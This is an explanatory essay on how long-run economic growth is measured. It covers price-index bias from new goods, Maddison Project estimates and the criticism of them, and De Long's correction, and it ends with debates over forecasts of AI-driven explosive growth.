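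The labourer of 1800 gained little from cheap light because he bought so little of it. A single price index can be right for everyone only if preferences are homothetic or all prices move together. Almås, Beatty and Crossley (2018) point out in *Lost in Translation* that this creates a contradiction in Costa's method. The method estimates one index for all households, but it works only because food shares fall with income, which means that no such index exists. When they corrected for this, they found that the method had overstated the bias in the 1990s by almost 40 percent.

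Official indices have the same difficulty. They weight each household by how much it spends, so they best describe a household well above the middle of the income distribution. Jaravel and Lashkari (2022), in *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences*, estimated growth in the United States while allowing spending patterns to vary with income. Prices there have risen more slowly for the goods that people buy more of as they get richer. Allowing for this lowered measured growth by 0.18 percentage points a year from 1955 to 2019. The standard method had understated the real consumption of households in 1955 by 11.5 percent. The correction is small compared with the gap between 40-fold and 190-fold, but it covers only 64 years in a country that was already rich.

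Changes in taste make the comparison even harder. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that a family brought from 1895 to the 1990s would marvel at many inventions but miss the dance halls and player pianos of its own time. They also note that people now spend money on guards and alarms because they fear crime, and that this spending adds to output without making anyone better off than in a safer time.

The calculation that gave a gain of 5 percent already allows for diminishing returns to extra light, because it weights light by what people spend on it. Statisticians are more likely to overstate the benefit when they treat a technical measure as if it were the benefit itself. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of computers, where more complex software used up much of the gain in speed and memory.

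The size of the growth since 1800 also depends on the comparison used. One comparison is based on the least money a person in 1991 could have had and still been as well off as someone in 1800. By Hulten's arithmetic, that sum must be well above $90, because food in 1991 cost more than that. The other is based on how much money a person in 1800 would have needed to live as well as an American in 1991. That sum could be far more than 190 times the average income of 1800, and no amount would have been enough for someone who needed penicillin.

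## What new goods and purchasing power parity do to the hockey stick graph

The hockey stick graph goes back much further than Bruegel, to centuries in which nobody measured output. According to Asterisk, most of its figures come from the Maddison Project, a database that the economic historian Angus Maddison began and University of Groningen researchers took over after his death in 2010. All the database's figures for the year 1 come from a single paper on the Roman Empire, Scheidel and Friesen's *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (2009).

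### A Roman income in wheat

Scheidel and Friesen measured Roman incomes in kilograms of wheat because prices varied too much between provinces for a single money figure to be meaningful. They estimated that a person needed the equivalent of 335 kg of wheat a year to survive, and assumed that a landless labourer's family had 30 percent more, or 436 kg per person. In six other pre-industrial economies, from Byzantium around the year 1000 to China in 1880, such families typically received about 64 percent of average output per person. Dividing 436 by 0.64 gives a Roman average of 681 kg. Scheidel and Friesen also estimated the average by adding up what Romans probably consumed, which gave 620 kg, and by adding up their incomes, which gave 490 to 600 kg. They regard the income-based estimate as a lower limit.

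The conversion from wheat to dollars uses Maddison's assumption that bare subsistence is worth $400 a year in 1990 international dollars. With taxes and investment included, Roman subsistence was an estimated 390 kg of wheat. Average output of 680 kg was therefore 1.74 times subsistence, or about $700. If subsistence is worth $350, which is also within the usual range, the result drops to $610.

Scheidel and Friesen call their work "controlled conjecture", which seems fair. Three sets of Roman records all give an unskilled wage of 3.6 to 3.8 kg of wheat a day, and comparisons with better-documented societies rule out very high or very low totals. But this evidence concerns only the ratio of 1.74, and the dollar figure also depends on the $400. The estimate is also for the middle of the second century, although the database lists it under the year 1.

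The database then has to compare Rome with countries whose people buy entirely different things. To do this, it assumes that the "underlying price structure of every nation's economy remains fixed over time", as quoted in Asterisk. British lighting shows how much the choice of prices matters. At 2000 prices, the average Briton's annual use of light rose from a quarter of a penny's worth in 1800 to about £32 worth in 2000. At 1800 prices, adjusted for inflation, it rose from about £9 to £104,000. The increase is hardly noticeable at modern prices, but at 1800 prices light dwarfs everything else in the economy. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare three ways of choosing the benchmark prices and discuss the biases of each.

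### Clark's criticism

In a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the numbers for the years before 1820 "fictions" and focuses his criticism mostly on the $400 figure. Of Maddison's 27 estimates for countries and regions in the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Maddison had no output data for those places and assumed that they were near subsistence. He also gave Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland exactly the same growth rate, 0.17 percent a year, from 1500 to 1820.

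Clark argues that $400 is far too low. A kilogram of white bread cost $1.55 in the United States in 1990, so $400 would have bought a little over 0.7 kg a day, or about 1,500 kilocalories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. Modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators eat a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it meat. Clark also calculates that an average income of $400 implies that a labourer earned enough to buy about 1.55 kg of bread a day, whereas English farm labourers in the 1440s earned enough to buy 9 kg.

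The choice of $400 also affects the slope of the graph's handle. Most countries had incomes well above $400 by 1820, when the data improve, so a graph that starts at $400 has to rise by then. Clark points out that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his estimates would show no growth between the year 1 and 1820. The Roman figure is just as sensitive to the price used. At Clark's price for bread, 680 kg would be worth about $1,050 instead of $700, although some of that difference pays for milling and baking.

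Maddison's defenders reply that critics can at least correct an explicit estimate. Asterisk reports that this happened for Britain in 2015, when new estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues replaced Maddison's. Bolt and van Zanden (2014), in *The Maddison Project*, found that recent research had changed the figures for early modern western Europe but confirmed Maddison's for Asia. Clark's own long-run figures have also been criticized, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books described his graph of incomes since 1000 BCE as "largely made up".

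The defence is strongest for countries like Britain that kept good records. The University of Groningen's announcement of the 2023 update mentions 13 countries with estimates reaching back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. For most of the world, researchers have much less evidence for correcting Maddison's figures. Better records of wages and harvests would also not settle how to value new goods.

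### De Long's fourfold correction

The economist Bradford De Long tried to put new goods into the graph in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), starting from Maddison's figures for output per person since 1820. He remarked that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his current income but could buy nothing invented after 1800, yet Maddison's method counts that restriction as no loss.

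To estimate the effect of new goods, De Long borrowed from growth models in which real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. If the old goods make up a quarter of the range, the range has grown fourfold, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He admits that he did this "somewhat arbitrarily". The method gives a new breakfast cereal the same weight as penicillin if people spend the same amount on each. De Long also published the figures without the correction and called them the ex-Nordhaus series.

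| Year | World output per person, with correction | Without correction (ex-Nordhaus) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $109 | $404 | 3.7 |
| 1500 | $138 | $512 | 3.7 |
| 1800 | $195 | $722 | 3.7 |
| 1900 | $679 | $1,263 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | $6,539 | $6,103 | 0.9 |

Between 1800 and 2000, output per person rises about 34-fold with the correction and 8.5-fold without it. De Long spreads the difference evenly over the two centuries, equivalent to a price-index bias of about 0.7 percent a year. That is slightly above Nordhaus's low assumption of 0.5 percent and half his high one, so the fourfold correction is fairly cautious by Nordhaus's standards.

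Both series use 1990 dollars and are equal in 1990, so the correction mostly lowers estimates of past income, which exposes it to Hulten's objection. De Long's corrected figure for the year 1300 is $89 a year, which at Clark's price would buy about 160 grams of bread a day, too little for anyone to live on. The uncorrected $331 would buy nearly 600 grams, which is also too little but less absurd.

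De Long assumed that people gained nothing from new goods before 1800, so the correction divides every figure before then by the same 3.7, and growth rates in that period don't change. Output per person rises by 41 percent from 1500 to 1800 in both series. The correction makes the blade of the hockey stick steeper but doesn't change the shape of the handle.

### Sugar, tea and coffee

That assumption is wrong, at least for England. In *Sweet Diversity*, Hersh and Voth (2022) studied the arrival of sugar, tea and coffee between 1600 and 1800. Adjusted for inflation, the price of sugar fell by about three-quarters over those two centuries, and the price of tea fell by 91 percent after 1690. By 1800, English working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on the three goods. Standard wage indices, which mostly follow the prices of bread, wheat and beer, show no lasting improvement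 in living standards over the period.

Hersh and Voth valued the new goods with a simplified version of the method Hausman used to value breakfast cereal. It needs only the share of spending that goes on the goods and the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The gain, as a share of income, is roughly half the spending share divided by the elasticity. In 1801, the spending share was 8.7 percent, so with an elasticity of 0.4 the gain is 0.087 / (2 × 0.4), or about 11 percent of income.

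Their main estimates with this method range from about 10 to 14 percent. A second method, which uses the whole path of prices and purchases over two centuries, gives 7 to 9 percent. The gain would fall below 3 percent only if the elasticity were above 1.43, far higher than any estimate they found.

The size of the gain is much less certain, because the formula gives enormous gains when the elasticity is small. Elasticities from earlier work by the historian Joel Mokyr imply a gain of 21 to 29 percent. Hersh and Voth used disruptions from wars at sea to isolate changes in supply, but found that people bought more sugar as its price rose. Because this result is implausible, they used the average elasticity for tea and coffee instead. Their import figures also leave out smuggling, which was widespread for tea.

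Even so, a gain of 10 percent would barely alter De Long's graph. Spread over 200 years, it adds about 0.05 percent a year to growth, compared with the 0.7 percent that his correction adds after 1800. The effect on world output would be smaller still, since most people did not drink sweet tea in 1800, and a full account would have to subtract the losses of the enslaved people who grew the sugar. Hersh and Voth suggest that potatoes, tomatoes and other new foods brought further gains, but those would have to be many times larger for growth before 1800 to resemble growth after it.

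### Counting people before 1800

Much of the debate about the distant past concerns total world output, and estimates of output before 1800 depend mostly on estimates of population. In De Long's uncorrected series, total output rises about 470-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800. Population grows 225-fold, from 4 million to 900 million, while output per person grows only 2.1-fold.

Even the 2.1 comes from population data. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. He assumed the same relationship held earlier, when more food meant more surviving children, and used population growth to estimate earlier incomes. Any correlation between population and output in his estimates for the years before 1800 therefore partly reflects this assumption.

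De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, noting that most long-run estimates are close to one another but that this doesn't make them correct. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

### Forecasts of AI-driven growth

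These figures have become important in arguments about AI. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the idea behind the forecasts as a feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop weakened when richer people began having fewer children. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, the loop might start again, and growth could speed up as it seems to have done in the past.

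In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used De Long's corrected series and divided history into hunting, farming and industry. He estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years in the farming period, with industry heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years. He calculated that after another shift of similar size, output would double every week or two. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used the ex-Nordhaus series instead and also concluded that history is consistent with extreme increases in growth.

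The choice of series matters less here than one might expect. Between 1800 and 2000, total world output doubled about every 25 years on average with the correction and every 34 years without it. Both intervals are far shorter than the earlier doubling time of 909 years.

AI Impacts found that the growth rate tended to rise with the size of the economy. If the growth rate g is proportional to output raised to some power B, then growth is exponential when B is zero. When B is greater than zero, each doubling comes faster than the last, and output reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years. AI Impacts' lower estimate of B is 0.5, so an economy growing at 1 percent a year would reach infinite output in 1/(0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years. Infinite output is impossible, so the pattern has to break at some point, and AI Impacts notes that growth fell well behind it during the twentieth century.

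In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of accelerating growth with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE. The median date at which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, but he concluded that the range of possible futures is very wide and includes both collapse and explosive growth.

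He also tested whether the model could predict later output from earlier data. Using only the data up to 1700, he projected output to 1820, and the actual figure was higher than about 95 percent of the projections. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and growth since 1990 has been unexpectedly slow. So the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past even in a model in which growth accelerates. De Long's correction would probably make the break sharper, since it raises the growth in world output between 1800 and 1900 from 3.2-fold to 6.3-fold and leaves earlier growth unchanged.

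Garfinkel argues that the early data can't support a long-run trend, and that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits them at least as well. A modest error in the data could turn apparent acceleration into a slowdown. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, then by 0.061 percent a year until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher than Kremer's estimate, those rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent.

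In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for these centuries were probably too noisy to use. He thought this weakened the case for acceleration but didn't refute it, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, where the data are better, and because explaining the same facts with separate growth periods takes more assumptions. Garfinkel's criticism removes most of the evidence that acceleration began thousands of years ago. It doesn't rule out another transition to faster growth, even if there has been only one so far.

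### When new goods slow measured growth

De Long's correction makes growth look faster because it counts the value of new goods. In August 2026, Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that new goods can also make people better off while slowing measured growth. In his example of an economy with food and string quartets, measured growth falls from 5 percent a year towards 1 percent. Statisticians average the two goods' growth rates, weighted by spending, and people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, the slower-growing good.

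Valuing the quartets correctly when they first appear would not solve this. Trammell agrees that surveys of what people would pay for new products could fix the usual problem of new goods if everyone had the same homothetic preferences. Without such preferences, growth still depends on which goods people are spending money on when each becomes more plentiful.

Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never speeds up. He compares it to books. Anyone can have as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since families became smaller. Before then, the world economy grew mainly by producing more people and what they needed to survive,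 and since then it has grown mainly by giving each person new kinds of goods.

Trammell still expects centuries with higher measured output to be more prosperous, so these problems don't reverse the direction of the hockey stick graph. He argues, however, that between two possible futures, the one with more new goods may have the lower growth rate. He thinks growth could be millions of times faster than today if robots could make everything, including more robots. But he sees a roughly 50% chance that measured growth will never exceed about ten times its current rate, partly because people may shift their spending to whatever remains scarce.

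When Trammell made a similar argument in an earlier post, a commenter replied that this was the drag from slow-growing sectors that economists call Baumol's cost disease. Factories become more productive every year, but a string quartet still needs four players, so concerts take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. The commenter showed that growth would slow in the same way if both goods had been available from the start. Trammell agreed that the mechanism was the same, but said that people usually blame the drag on work that only humans can do, whereas new goods could cause it even after machines did all production. He added that he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost to growth from full automation.
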